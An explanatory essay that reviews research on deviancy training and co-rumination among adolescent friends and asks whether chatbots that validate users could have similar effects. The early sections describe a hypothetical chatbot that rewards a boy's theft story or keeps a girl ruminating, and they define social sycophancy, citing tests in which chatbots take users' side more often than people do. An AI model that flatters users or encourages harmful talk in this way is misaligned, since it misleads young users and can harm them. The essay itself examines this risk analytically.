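# Could validating chatbots reproduce deviancy training and co-rumination in adolescents?

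## What are deviancy training, co-rumination and validating chatbots?

Deviancy training and co-rumination are terms from developmental psychology for two ways adolescent friends can harm each other. In deviancy training, friends reward each other's talk about breaking rules. In co-rumination, they discuss problems with each other repeatedly and at length, and feel worse as a result. Research on both concerns teenagers talking to teenagers. Some teenagers now take the same boasts and worries to chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language and often agree readily with the user. Whether chatbots can affect teenagers in the same ways as friends is an open question.

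Two invented conversations show what the terms mean. In the first, a fourteen-year-old boy mentions a maths test, and his friend keeps looking at his phone. Then the boy says he walked out of a shop with a can of energy drink under his jacket, and the friend laughs. The boy adds that the guard was standing right there. The friend laughs harder and asks what else would fit under the jacket. Ten minutes later, the boy is claiming he took three cans, and they are talking about stealing headphones.

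In the other invented conversation, a girl of the same age tells her best friend about a quarrel with a classmate, for the fifth time that week. The friend asks her to start again from the message that set it off, then asks what the classmate meant by "whatever" and who else she has told. They work through what might happen at a party on Saturday, each possibility worse than the last. Neither suggests ringing the classmate or going out for some air. By the end the two girls feel closer, but the one who had the quarrel feels terrible.

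The boys' conversation is an example of deviancy training, in which peers reward each other's talk of rule-breaking with laughter or approval, and such talk and behaviour then increase. In a talk summarized in the National Academies' *Peer-Led and Peer-Focused Programs*, the psychologist Thomas Dishion, who developed the idea with colleagues, described how a child mentions something deviant, a peer laughs, the child escalates the story and the peer encourages more. Observers code rule-breaking talk from recordings, counting conversation about breaking rules, laws or norms. Dishion, Spracklen and colleagues (1996), in *Deviancy Training in Male Adolescent Friendships*, filmed 186 boys aged 13 and 14 with their friends and coded whether the topic was rule-breaking or normative, and whether the listener laughed or paused. When both boys had been arrested before, rule-breaking talk and laughter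 followed each other, while in the other pairs laughter went with normative talk.

That contrast explains the word "training". All the boys laughed at something, but they laughed at different kinds of talk. Psychologists call this differential reinforcement, which means rewarding one kind of behaviour more than another and so shifting behaviour towards the rewarded kind. In the invented example, talk about the theft got a laugh and talk about the maths test got no response. In *Observed Normativity and Deviance in Friendship Dyads’ Conversations About Sex*, van de Bongardt, Reitz and colleagues (2016) point out that the idea also spans two timescales. The talk and its reward take seconds or minutes, while the problem behaviour that researchers link to them develops over years.

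*Problem Talk in Adolescence* (Bastin, Mezulis and colleagues, 2021) quotes the standard definition of co-rumination, "excessively discussing personal problems within a dyadic relationship". The questionnaire used in the study covers nine aspects of it, including talking about problems instead of doing something else, returning to the same problem, urging the friend to go on, speculating about causes and consequences, and dwelling on bad feelings. One item is about whether the friends try to work out every bad thing that might happen because of the problem. The questionnaire relies on a teenager's own report about a closest friend, whereas Dishion's group watched the friends talk.

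Co-rumination is partly a form of support, which makes it easy to mistake for support alone. Bastin and colleagues summarize research linking it both to closer friendships and to more symptoms of depression and anxiety. According to *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*, a report on a trial with Dutch schoolgirls, confiding in a friend becomes harmful when passive, repeated sharing is the default. Problems then seem larger and unsolvable, and bad feelings rise particularly when nobody tries to move on to distraction or problem-solving.

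Deviancy training and co-rumination are both routes to peer contagion, the spread of harmful behaviour or feelings between peers through mutual influence. *Peer Influence during Adolescence* cites a typical finding that, among pupils in grades 6 to 8, a best friend's depressive symptoms were associated with the pupil's own symptoms eleven months later. Psychologists sort the outcomes into internalizing problems (distress turned inward, such as depression and anxiety) and externalizing problems (conduct directed outward, such as aggression and delinquency). Researchers have mostly studied externalizing problems in work on deviancy training and internalizing problems in work on co-rumination.

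### A chatbot in the friend's place

Suppose the boy types his story to a chatbot, which replies with amusement and asks how he got past the guard. For the same harm to follow, several things would have to be true. He would have to bring such stories to a chatbot regularly enough for its replies to matter. The replies would have to be warmer or livelier than the ones about his maths test, because equal enthusiasm about everything would give him no particular reason to favour theft. He would also have to value the chatbot's amusement. A fourteen-year-old values a friend's laugh because he values the friend's opinion, and it isn't obvious that he would value generated amusement in the same way. Finally, the replies would have to affect what he does in shops.

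The girl's case requires less in one respect, because the chatbot would not have to approve of anything. It would have to keep her talking about the quarrel, by asking for more detail and offering more guesses about what the classmate meant, and she would have to keep returning to it. She would also have to end up worse off than she would have been otherwise. That last condition is hard to pin down because it depends on what she would have done instead. She might have spent the evening with the friend who asks for a fifth retelling, with a sensible older sister, or alone with the same thoughts, and a chatbot could easily be worse than the sister and better than the friend.

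A chatbot is not a peer and has no delinquency or depression of its own to pass on, so it cannot spread them by contagion in the full sense. But the reward for talking about them may not have to come from a peer. Gottfredson (2010), in *Deviancy training*, describes an after-school programme for middle-school pupils that included lessons meant to prevent drug use and violence. The group leader who taught the lessons most faithfully, and got on best with the pupils, also tended to laugh and smile at their stories about drugs and delinquency. Pupils at that leader's site were later more inclined than the comparison group to think illegal and risky behaviour common and acceptable (an effect size of 0.30, which Gottfredson calls moderate). At sites with weaker teaching, the difference was near zero. Gottfredson treats this as suggestive and allows that it may have been a fluke. Still, a well-meaning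 person outside the peer group may have encouraged deviance as a friend would, by being easy to talk to.

### What a chatbot can validate

Validation means telling someone that their feelings, beliefs or actions make sense, and it matters a great deal which of these a chatbot validates. If it tells the girl that anyone would be hurt by a message like that, it validates a feeling. If it says the classmate was obviously trying to humiliate her, it validates a belief. If it says she is right to get the classmate dropped from Saturday's party, it validates an action.

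These commit the speaker to different things. The girl is hurt whatever the classmate intended, and saying that her hurt is understandable doesn't judge who was right in the quarrel. Her belief about humiliation may be false, and the chatbot has heard only one side. The action will affect a third person who is not in the conversation. The same distinctions apply to the boy's story. A listener can understand that he felt a thrill, or was afraid of looking timid, without accepting his theory that nobody loses because shops budget for theft, and without praising him for stealing the can.

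Validation of feelings, beliefs and actions can be hard to separate in practice. A chatbot can move from one to the next within three sentences, and a teenager told that her anger makes sense may well think the chatbot is taking her side in the quarrel. The distinction is still needed when judging chatbots, because a rule against all validation would forbid acknowledging that she is hurt as well as endorsing what she plans to do about it.

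Validation also overlaps only partly with the two peer processes. The boy's friend laughed without asserting anything, and the girl's friend mostly asked questions. A chatbot could likewise reward a theft story by showing interest, or keep a worry going with sympathetic questions, without ever stating agreement. Anyone who counted only statements of agreement would miss both. A reply can also validate the girl's feeling and then turn to what she would like to happen on Saturday, which her friend never did.

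Social sycophancy is excessive validation, in which a chatbot affirms the user's actions, views or self-image more than the facts or other people would support. In a quarrel there is often no fact to check against, so researchers can compare how often chatbots and people take the user's side when given the same story. Tests of this kind have found that chatbots do so more often. Plain sycophancy, such as abandoning a correct sum because the user objects, is easier to spot.

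The term "AI companion" is more useful here if it covers any chatbot built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, including general assistants used this way. Robb's *AI Companions*, a presentation of survey work by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, used a narrower definition. It covered customized digital companions and role-play with fictional characters, but left out homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions. That definition is sensible for counting users of one type of product, but it is too narrow for this question because a teenager can use the same assistant for chemistry homework in the afternoon and to talk about a quarrel that night.

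The Washington Times (2026) reported that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for help with sadness, anger, nerves or stress. The figure covers chatbots in the wider sense, including general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini as well as Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. It comes from a nationally representative survey of 1,009 young people, which RAND ran in November 2025, according to its *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Because the survey included young adults, the share among teenagers alone may be somewhat different.

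### Telling influence from selection

Teenagers resemble their friends, and there are two standard explanations. One is selection, in which similar people choose each other, as when boys who already steal befriend other boys who steal. The other is influence, in which friends change each other after they meet. *Beyond Homophily* (Brechwald and Prinstein, 2011) calls this change "socialization" and reports that decades of research generally support both explanations. It is also possible that neither applies. Cohen and Prinstein (2006) warn that a friend's behaviour may simply be a marker for an unmeasured factor that pushes both friends the same way, such as school climate, neighbourhood violence or how closely parents keep watch.

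With chatbots the choice isn't mutual, but the teenager still decides whether to open the program, which character or assistant to talk to, and what to bring up. If loneliness leads teenagers to use chatbots, chatbot users will be lonelier than other teenagers even if the chatbots have no effect on their loneliness.

A study's design limits how well it can separate these explanations. A cross-sectional study measures everything at one time, so it can show that two things occur together but little more. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found poorer mental health among those who used AI when in emotional distress. JED's Kayla Anderson cautions in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data cannot show whether the AI use contributes to the distress or results from it.

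A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, so it can establish what came first. When Dishion and colleagues followed the boys they had filmed, the pattern of rule-breaking talk and laughter predicted increases in self-reported delinquency over the next two years, even after accounting for how delinquent the boys already were. This is much better evidence than a single survey, but the unmeasured causes that Cohen and Prinstein describe could still explain the result. For example, if a girl's parents separate in March, the separation might lead her to use a chatbot in April and leave her depressed by June. A study with measurements in April and June would find that chatbot use came before depression, even though the separation caused both.

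Randomized studies deal with this by assigning people to groups at random, which makes the groups alike on average, even in respects nobody measured. This protection covers only what was randomized. In the after-school study, researchers randomly assigned 447 pupils to either the programme or occasional recreational events, but they did not randomize the group leader's laughter, so something else about that leader or school could have produced the result, as Gottfredson says. In 2010 Gottfredson judged all the research on deviancy training up to then to be correlational and proposed an experiment. Teachers would deliver the same lessons to two randomly formed groups. In one group they would encourage open talk about drugs and other deviant acts, and leaders and peers could show approval. In the other they would discourage such talk, and especially any reward for it. Observers would check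 that the reactions differed, and researchers would then measure later misbehaviour.

The same design suits chatbots, and in one way suits them better, because a developer can keep a chatbot's response style constant for a month, which researchers can't do with a teenager's best friend. Two versions could give the same information and differ only in how they react when a teenager boasts or retells a problem for the fifth time. An experiment could then test whether a chatbot's response style changes what a teenager later says, feels or does.

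The three verbs need separate measurements. A boy might boast more to a chatbot that responds approvingly, without stealing more than before. A girl might leave each conversation feeling better but be more depressed by the end of term. A one-afternoon experiment can detect a change in talk or mood, but the peer research is about harm that builds up over months and years.

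## How do friends train each other in rule-breaking, and how good is the evidence?

The evidence for deviancy training begins with a 1996 study in which Dishion and colleagues filmed boys with their friends. Coders judged only the topic and the listener's reaction, which takes little guessing about what a boy is thinking.

The researchers found that pairs who reacted more positively to rule-breaking talk also did more of it, in a linear relationship. Within pairs, they used sequential analysis, which compares how often the listener laughs just after rule-breaking talk with how often he laughs in general. If he laughs at one moment in ten overall but at three in ten just after a story about stealing, the story is probably causing the laughter. This analysis found the two-way pattern of talk and laughter in pairs where both boys had arrest records.

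Pairs in which only one boy had a record did not show that pattern, so having a delinquent friend was not enough to produce it. Dishion and colleagues think that rule-breaking gives some boys common ground, and that their good moments together center on it. On that reading, two boys who may not get on easily with other people have found a subject they both enjoy and keep returning to, and their laughter is not simply approval of theft.

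The Oregon researchers filmed the boys with a friend again at 15 or 16 and at 17 or 18. Most boys brought a different friend each time, but they talked about much the same things. Deviant and violent talk between friends was also associated with violence in adolescence, after the researchers controlled for childhood antisocial behaviour and coercive discipline at home. The change of friends makes the result harder to interpret, because a boy whose conversations stay the same may be choosing friends who will laugh at deviant talk, or he may be steering the conversation himself, whoever he is with.

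Other studies of recorded conversations have linked deviant talk to further outcomes. In one that van de Bongardt and colleagues describe, 206 boys aged 17 and 18 spent five minutes talking with a friend about what they liked and disliked about the girls they knew. Hostile talk predicted later aggression towards a female partner. *Dyadic coregulation and deviant talk in adolescent friendships* reports that, among 711 ethnically diverse adolescents, deviant content in conversations at age 16 or 17 strongly predicted problem substance use in early adulthood. Few observation studies have included girls. Van de Bongardt and colleagues knew of only two earlier ones, in which girls engaged in deviant talk less often than boys.

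### The matching law

The straight line in the 1996 results is an instance of the matching law, which psychologists first worked out with animals responding for food. Given two ways of earning food, an animal divides its effort between them in roughly the proportion in which they pay. Applied to the boys, the law predicts that the share of talk that is about rule-breaking will equal the share of rewards that rule-breaking talk earns. Simon and Baum (2017), in *Allocation of speech in conversation*, set out the general form, which for two kinds of talk is

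B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)

Here B₁ is the amount of rule-breaking talk, B₂ is the amount of normative talk, and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards each receives. Suppose two boys talk for 20 minutes and the listener laughs 30 times, 12 at rule-breaking and 18 at other things. Rule-breaking gets 40% of the laughs, so the law predicts that it will take up 40% of the talk, or eight minutes.

Real behaviour seldom fits so neatly, and a later version of the law adds two adjustable numbers:

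B₁ / B₂ = b × (r₁ / r₂)ˢ

The exponent s is sensitivity, or how closely behaviour follows the rewards. Behaviour follows them exactly at s = 1 and ignores them at s = 0. Simon and Baum give 0.8 as typical of laboratory experiments, a slight shortfall known as undermatching. The multiplier b is bias, a preference for one option regardless of the rewards. If the boy in the example has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a bias of 0.5, which favours ordinary talk, the ratio becomes 0.5 × (12/18)^0.8, or about 0.36. Rule-breaking then takes up about 27% of the conversation, a little over five minutes, although the laughs are the same.

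*Matching in an Undisturbed Natural Human Environment* (McDowell and Caron, 2010) fitted the classic and modern equations to Oregon Youth Study conversations between 210 boys at risk of delinquency and their friends. Only the modern equations described the boys' talk accurately. McDowell and Caron took this as evidence that principles known from laboratory experiments also govern ordinary social behaviour.

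But a good fit to the matching law may prove much less than it seems. Simon and Baum point out that under some conditions the law is true by arithmetic. Suppose a friend laughs at one remark in four, whatever it is about. A boy who makes 48 remarks about rule-breaking and 72 about other things will get 12 laughs for the rule-breaking and 18 for the rest. Rule-breaking makes up 40% of his remarks and gets 40% of the laughs, so the law holds perfectly. If he made 12 remarks about rule-breaking and 108 others, he would get 3 laughs and 27, and the law would again hold perfectly, at 10%. In symbols, if every remark has the same chance p of a laugh, then r₁ = pB₁ and r₂ = pB₂, and p cancels out of the equation. The law therefore holds even though this friend has no preference between theft and maths tests and has taught the boy nothing.

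Differential reinforcement requires that one kind of talk be more likely to get a laugh than another. If a friend laughs at half of a boy's remarks about rule-breaking and an eighth of his other remarks, then 24 remarks about rule-breaking and 144 others get 12 and 18 laughs, as before. Rule-breaking is now 14% of his talk but gets 40% of the laughs. If he responds to rewards as the matching law describes, he should shift towards talking about rule-breaking. To detect training, a researcher would need to observe that imbalance and then the shift. The 1996 sequential analysis comes closer to this than the matching analysis does, because it tests whether laughter is more likely to follow one kind of talk.

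However, the Oregon researchers did not control the friends' laughter. Simon and Baum object that McDowell and Caron's study therefore cannot show whether the friend's reactions shaped the boy's talk or the boy's talk shaped the reactions. In their own experiment, they controlled the approval. Nine German-speaking adults each held two 90-minute discussions with a pair of women who secretly worked for the researchers and voiced approval on a preset schedule. If approval worked as a reward in the way food does, the participants should have talked more to whichever woman approved more often. They showed no systematic tendency to do so, and talked more to the woman who talked less. Earlier experiments of this type had given contradictory results. Adults deciding which stranger to address are in a very different situation from a boy deciding whether to tell his friend about a theft, and scheduled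 approval is a poor substitute for real laughter. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that any expression of approval will steer a conversation.

In *Bias and Undermatching in Delinquent Boys' Verbal Behavior*, also from 2010, McDowell and Caron compared 81 of the at-risk Oregon boys by how deviant they were. As a group, the boys leaned strongly towards normative talk. The more deviant boys leaned that way less, but their talk also followed their friends' reactions less closely. McDowell and Caron suggest that positive social responses may lose some of their value for these boys. If so, greater sensitivity to friends' approval doesn't by itself explain why some boys are more deviant. Laughter may have reinforced their deviant talk when they were younger, so that by 13 or 14 it needed less encouragement, but conversations filmed at one age can't settle that.

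### Longer bouts and younger children

Counting rule-breaking talk doesn't show how a conversation develops. In *Deviant Talk in Adolescent Friendships*, Granic and Dishion (2003) timed each bout of deviant talk between 102 high-risk adolescents and their friends to see whether the bouts grew longer as the conversation went on. Suppose one pair has four bouts lasting 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds, and another has the same four in reverse order. Both pairs spend 100 seconds on deviant talk, but only the first pair's bouts grow longer. Granic and Dishion call this lengthening pattern an attractor, a state that a conversation falls into and that gets harder to leave.

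The measure predicted arrests, expulsion from school and drug abuse three years later, even after Granic and Dishion controlled for earlier problem behaviour, coercion in the family and association with deviant peers. The last control matters most here because it means that the course of the conversation helped predict these outcomes beyond what association with deviant peers could predict. This doesn't show that the friend's reactions lengthened the bouts, since a teenager with more to tell will also talk for longer.

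Something similar happens well before adolescence. Snyder and colleagues (2005), in *Deviancy training and association with deviant peers in young children*, studied 267 boys and girls in kindergarten and first grade. Children who began with many conduct problems were more likely to associate with deviant peers, and children with deviant peers engaged in more deviant talk and role-playing. Associating with deviant peers and engaging in this talk and role-playing both predicted growth in conduct problems on the playground, in the classroom and at home. These results look like evidence of both selection into deviant peer groups and later influence by those peers.

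*Peer deviancy training and peer coercion*, a follow-up of a sample of the same size, examined the two processes separately. Coercion by other children in kindergarten predicted overt conduct problems, such as fighting, in third and fourth grade, while deviancy training predicted covert ones, such as stealing. This is useful evidence because a general tendency to get into trouble would more naturally link both experiences to both kinds of problem. The pattern is easier to explain if children learn different things from being pushed around and from having peers laugh along with them.

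*Friendships and deviancy training in young children* looked separately at children who gave examples of and rewards for misbehaviour and children who received them. Both giving and receiving were common, even in this low-risk sample and in friendships between a disruptive child and a non-disruptive one, but behaviour problems were associated mainly with giving. This fits poorly with the idea that rewards teach misbehaviour, because the child who is rewarded should then be the one who changes. One possible explanation is that disruptive children are readier to find misbehaviour funny, in which case some of the laughter in these studies is a symptom of the listener's deviance as well as a cause of the speaker's.

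### What happened when adults put at-risk teenagers together

If friends can train each other in rule-breaking, a programme that brings troubled teenagers together might do harm, whatever it teaches. The earliest case that researchers cite is the Cambridge–Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in the late 1930s. According to Gottfredson's detailed account, the study formed 325 matched pairs of boys and, with few exceptions, chose at random which boy in each pair would get help. Counsellors then visited the homes of the boys chosen for help about twice a month for an average of five and a half years, befriended the boys, and arranged tutoring and medical care.

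Joan McCord traced the men three decades later. Two-thirds of the helped men who replied said that the programme had done them good, but equal numbers of helped and unhelped men had criminal convictions. Among the men with criminal records, 78% of those who had received help had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of the others. Among the men who had died, those who had received help had died six years younger on average. Deviancy training was not an obvious explanation, because most of the help had gone to boys individually. However, about half of the boys had also gone to summer camp, where they had time to brag to each other without much supervision.

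Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999), in *When Interventions Harm*, re-examined the camps. Gottfredson reports that boys who had gone once did no worse than their matched partners, but that the ratio of bad outcomes was ten to one for boys who had gone more than once. The researchers considered this finding alongside a modern trial, the Adolescent Transitions Program, and concluded that grouping high-risk young adolescents could increase problem behaviour. In a press release carried by ScienceBlog, they advised against such groups but thought that grouping might work better in middle childhood. Later findings on deviancy training among five-year-olds make grouping in middle childhood look less safe.

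The Adolescent Transitions Program compared groups for parents, groups for teenagers, and a combination of the two with control groups. Poulin, Dishion and Burraston (2001) found that self-reported smoking and teacher-reported delinquency increased over three years among the teenagers who had met in groups, especially those who had started with little delinquency. This seems to conflict with the 1999 article, which describes high-risk youth as the most vulnerable. Both can be true if the danger is greatest for teenagers who are at risk but not yet very delinquent, since they have the most to learn from the others.

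Weiss, Caron and colleagues (2005) disputed nearly all of this in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*. ("Iatrogenic" means that the treatment causes the harm.) They called the evidence for deviancy training among friends outside treatment convincing, but doubted that treatment groups add much. Teenagers spend about a third of their waking hours with peers, and those whom adults select for delinquency programmes probably already have delinquent friends. A weekly session adds little to that contact, and an adult is there to object.

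Weiss and colleagues also found weaknesses in the individual studies. In the Cambridge–Somerville study, counsellors chose which boys went to camp, and they may have chosen boys who were already doing badly. The camps were not full of high-risk boys. No harm was visible when treatment ended or at a follow-up five to ten years later, which would be odd if the boys had trained each other at camp. The list of "undesirable outcomes" included schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which summer camp is unlikely to cause. In the Adolescent Transitions Program, breath tests for smoking pointed in the same direction as the teenagers' own reports but were not statistically significant. Parents reported no significant rise in problem behaviour. The effects on teacher-reported delinquency at two and three years were marginal, and the researchers had not randomly assigned one of the two control groups.

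Weiss and colleagues then pooled 66 studies of treatment for conduct problems, covering 115 separate treatments, about half of which involved a peer group. They measured each effect as the gap between treated and untreated youth in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning improvement. The average effect was 0.79 for treatments with a peer group and 0.68 for those without one, a difference that was not significant. Treatments with a peer group were significantly less likely to have a negative effect (8% against 12%). Weiss and colleagues also looked separately at the treatments where harm seemed most likely, which brought together only antisocial youth, aged 10 to 14, for delinquency or aggression. The average effect there was lower, at 0.52, and one result in eleven was negative. Of their 18 new tests, 17 did not support the idea that groups do harm or that deviancy training explains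 it.

Critics of group treatment had cited an earlier review by Mark Lipsey, in which 29% of studies of delinquency treatment found negative effects. Weiss and colleagues reply that when the average benefit is small, some studies will always show negative results by chance. The average effect in Lipsey's review was between 0.10 and 0.20. The treatments that did worst were vocational training and "deterrence" programmes, while group counselling had a positive effect. Weiss and colleagues also doubt that deviancy training explains the results of a review by Ang and Hughes, in which social skills training had an effect of 0.55 in groups made up entirely of antisocial youth, 0.60 in mixed groups and 0.78 when given individually. They had seen the same gap between group and individual treatment for other kinds of problem, where deviancy training is an unlikely cause. The gap could instead arise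 because a therapist with eight children has less time for each.

These averages are reassuring about the typical published treatment group but less so about groups in general, because 87% of the group treatments in the pool used behavioural techniques, mostly cognitive-behavioural therapy or social skills training. In such sessions, a therapist leads the group through exercises. Weiss and colleagues found no significant difference between types of treatment, but they had so few non-behavioural groups to compare that they could easily have missed one. They also found signs that unfavourable studies had gone unpublished, both for treatments with a peer group and for those without.

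Programmes with less structure have a worse record. Gottfredson reviews two evaluations of large after-school programmes with a lot of unstructured time. Participants in both reported more drug use or other conduct problems. In a comparison of 35 programmes, the smaller ones had better effects on delinquency. In the randomised after-school trial described earlier, observers coded about 3,000 five-minute stretches of activity. Peers rewarded defiant or inappropriate behaviour in 55 to 57% of their responses during lessons and academic work, and in 69 to 76% during recreation and snack time. Violence was also more common when activities were less structured, although Gottfredson notes that the violence may have caused the loss of structure.

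In the same observations, the adults' usual response to misbehaviour was neutral, and their presence did not cancel out the encouragement from peers. This counts against Weiss and colleagues' argument that an adult in the room will object to deviance. Gottfredson describes an earlier programme in Charleston, South Carolina, where specialists counselled and tutored high-risk pupils in small groups. In one of the seven schools, those pupils reported considerably more drug use than the controls (an effect of 0.52) and were more likely to leave school (30% against 17%). When researchers interviewed that school's specialists, the specialists could not state the principles behind the programme and seemed to be working from personal theories of how to help.

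Structure and leadership probably explain part of the disagreement. They can't explain all of it, because the Adolescent Transitions Program used cognitive-behavioural groups run by experienced people and still produced the troubling results on smoking. The mix of members may also matter, since ordinary classmates might not laugh at talk of rule-breaking, but the direct evidence for this is thin. Weiss and colleagues had only six mixed treatments and found no significant difference, and Ang and Hughes's 0.60 against 0.55 is hardly a difference at all. Nobody in Massachusetts or Charleston measured who laughed at what, so the harm in both cases may be real but have another cause.

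### Selection, influence and shared causes

The same doubt applies to the films as to the programmes, because the boys chose whom to sit beside. Researchers have tried to separate selection from influence by studying whole social networks. They ask every pupil in a class or year group to name friends and report offences, and repeat the questions later. They then use a statistical model to estimate the strength of each process from the changes in the answers. The model also accounts for tendencies unrelated to crime, such as befriending a friend's friends.

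Studies have reached different results on whether friends influence each other's delinquency. Weerman, Wilcox and Sullivan (2017), in *The Short-Term Dynamics of Peers and Delinquent Behavior*, summarize earlier work in which Knecht and colleagues found selection without influence, Weerman found modest influence without selection, and Haynie and colleagues found both. The studies differed in their samples and in the time between surveys, which was usually three months to a year.

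To measure change over shorter intervals, Weerman and colleagues surveyed 155 ninth-graders, the whole network at a Kentucky high school, five times, two weeks or less apart. Over that period, the pupils showed no significant tendency to choose friends for their delinquency or to move towards their friends' level of it. Their offending did rise and fall with how much time they spent hanging around with friends away from adults, and with their drinking and marijuana use. Weerman and colleagues call these situational effects. A friend can provide an audience, a lookout or a dare without having a lasting effect on anyone's character. Deviancy training is a slower process, and ten weeks may be too short to detect it.

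Network studies are also an imprecise test of deviancy training, because they usually record how delinquent a friend is but not how he reacts to talk of rule-breaking. A delinquent friend who changes the subject counts the same as one who laughs. This may be why conversation measures like Granic and Dishion's can predict trouble in cases where the number of delinquent friends predicts little.

Such a tally predicted very little in a British sample. Brewer, Saunders and colleagues (2020), in *Antisocial cognition as a mediator of the peer influence effect*, followed 683 young people aged 11 to 17 with moderate to severe antisocial behaviour. They tested whether having delinquent friends at six months led to attitudes that favour fighting at twelve months, and whether those attitudes led to more antisocial behaviour at eighteen months. They found this indirect effect, but it was tiny (a standardized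 effect of 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). The total effect of delinquent friends, 0.06, was not statistically significant. An unmeasured factor that correlated at 0.25 with both attitudes and behaviour would be enough to reduce the indirect effect to zero. Because these young people already had serious behaviour problems when the study began, their friends may have had little left to teach them.

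Decrop and McCart (2026), in *It's Okay, Everyone Else Is Doing It*, studied a related route, moral disengagement, which means the ways people justify to themselves the harm they do, such as deciding that the victim deserved it or that everyone does it. A group that laughs at theft stories gives its members practice in making such excuses. The study interviewed 1,354 young offenders 11 times over seven years, starting when they were 16 on average. Moral disengagement and the number of delinquent friends fell together as the offenders grew up, and those who started high on one tended to stay high on the other. But when Decrop and McCart tested whether a rise in one came before a rise in the other, they found only small effects at scattered points. More delinquent friends predicted more moral disengagement at around 19 to 21, with effects of 0.05 to 0.07. In the other direction, moral disengagement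 predicted more delinquent friends at two points and fewer at two others. These results seem more consistent with the two changing together than with one driving the other.

Something outside the friendship may lead a teenager both to deviant friends and to delinquency. *Beyond deviancy-training* (2019) followed 184 adolescents from age 13 to 27 and found that coercive exchanges between parent and teenager predicted association with deviant friends, even after accounting for the teenager's own delinquency. Deviant friendships in turn preceded worse relations with peers. A boy who is always fighting with his parents has reasons both to be out of the house with the wrong people and to get into trouble, so Granic and Dishion's control for family coercion is valuable.

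An experiment can avoid these problems, though its setting is more artificial. In *Determinants of Rule-Breaking in Adolescence*, Hoyer, Sijtsema and colleagues (2025) gave 629 Dutch pupils aged 11 to 19 a simple task on a tablet. Each pupil moved a circle towards a red traffic light and was told to wait until it turned green, which took 12 seconds. Pupils began with 20 lottery tickets for a gift voucher and lost one every second, which gave them a reason to break the rule. The researchers then asked what each pupil would do if 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 out of 100 peers had broken it.

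Pupils broke the rule much more often when more of their peers did. The effect was about as large among younger pupils as among older ones. It was substantially larger among girls than boys, which is a reason for caution about a literature based mostly on films of boys. The researchers set the peers' behaviour themselves, so pupils' choice of peers cannot explain the result. This is good evidence that peers' example can cause rule-breaking, at least when the rule is trivial and the prize is a €20 voucher. The experiment did not test the central claim of deviancy training, because pupils saw only how many others had crossed. They earned tickets for crossing early, but no friend was there to watch or approve.

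## When does talking over problems with a friend make a teenager worse?

Research on friendship had linked confiding to closer relationships, while research on coping had linked dwelling on bad experiences to emotional difficulties. In 2002, Amanda Rose, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, proposed that the same kind of conversation could have both effects, and called it co-rumination.

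Rose's questionnaire has 27 statements about how a teenager usually talks with a closest friend of the same sex. The teenager rates each statement from 1 (not at all true) to 5 (really true), and the average rating is the co-rumination score. One statement, described in *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas* (Balsamo, Carlucci and colleagues, 2015), is that the friends will spend their time together on a problem no matter what else they could be doing. In *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks*, Malamut and Andrews (2026) asked Finnish pupils whether they and a friend keep talking after both know all the details, and whether they talk for a long time about how upset the problem has made them. None of the questionnaire's nine areas covers whether the talk leads to a solution or a plan. Two girls who spend an hour discussing a quarrel with a classmate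 and then agree on what to say to that classmate could score as high as two who talk for just as long and agree on nothing.

Rose gave the questionnaire to 608 pupils in grades 3, 5, 7 and 9. Pupils who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls co-ruminated more than boys, which helped explain both their closer friendships and their greater distress. Rose then compared co-rumination with two simpler habits that overlap with it, confiding in a friend and dwelling on one's own unhappiness alone. The overlap with confiding accounted for the link with satisfying friendships, and the overlap with dwelling on unhappiness alone accounted for the link with distress. If those links are causal, a girl could tell her friend about a quarrel and get the closeness without most of the harm, as long as they didn't keep going back over it.

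### How distress and closeness feed each other

Rose, Carlson and Waller (2007) followed pupils in grades 3 to 9 for six months to see whether co-rumination comes before distress. Co-rumination predicted depression and anxiety only in girls, according to the summary in Luo and Luo (2025), *The association of Big-Five personality with co-rumination and its trade-off effect*. It also predicted closer friendships, and Bastin, Vanhalst and colleagues (2017) note in *Co-Brooding and Co-Reflection as Differential Predictors of Depressive Symptoms and Friendship Quality* that this benefit did not differ between boys and girls.

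The gain in friendship can keep teenagers co-ruminating. *Talking Together, Thinking Alone* (Felton, Cole and colleagues, 2019) found that co-rumination and good friendship each predicted the other among 360 young people. Distress can also increase co-rumination. *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* (Van Zalk and Tillfors, 2017) surveyed Swedish teenagers three times, eight months apart. Those with more depressive symptoms at the second survey co-ruminated more by the third, but this pattern did not appear between the first and second surveys.

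Together, these results describe a loop. A girl who is upset talks to her friend, the talk brings them closer, and the closeness makes another such talk more likely. If the talk also leaves her unhappier, she has more to bring to the next one. The loop can continue even if she never feels any relief. *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* suggests that intimacy and validation may reinforce co-rumination. Sympathy would then play much the same role here as laughter does in deviancy training, though the friend who offers it usually means to help.

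### How strong is the link?

Bastin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Spendelow, Simonds and Avery (2017) as evidence that adolescents who co-ruminate more also report more depressive symptoms. Among the Finnish pupils, the correlation between scores on the co-rumination questionnaire and internalizing symptoms was 0.30, so the two measures shared about 9% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Balsamo and colleagues found a correlation with depression of only 0.10 in 461 Italian adults, or about 1% of the variation.

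Results conflict on the harder question of whether co-rumination predicts a change in symptoms. Starr and Davila, in *Clarifying co-rumination*, followed 83 early adolescent girls. Co-rumination was associated with depressive symptoms at the time but did not predict whether they later rose or fell, except among girls with more romantic experience, for whom it predicted a rise. Van Zalk and Tillfors found no direct effect of co-rumination on later depression in either of their eight-month intervals (standardized effects of −0.02 and 0.02). Their study measured co-rumination with online friends, which may not work in the same way as co-rumination with a best friend at school.

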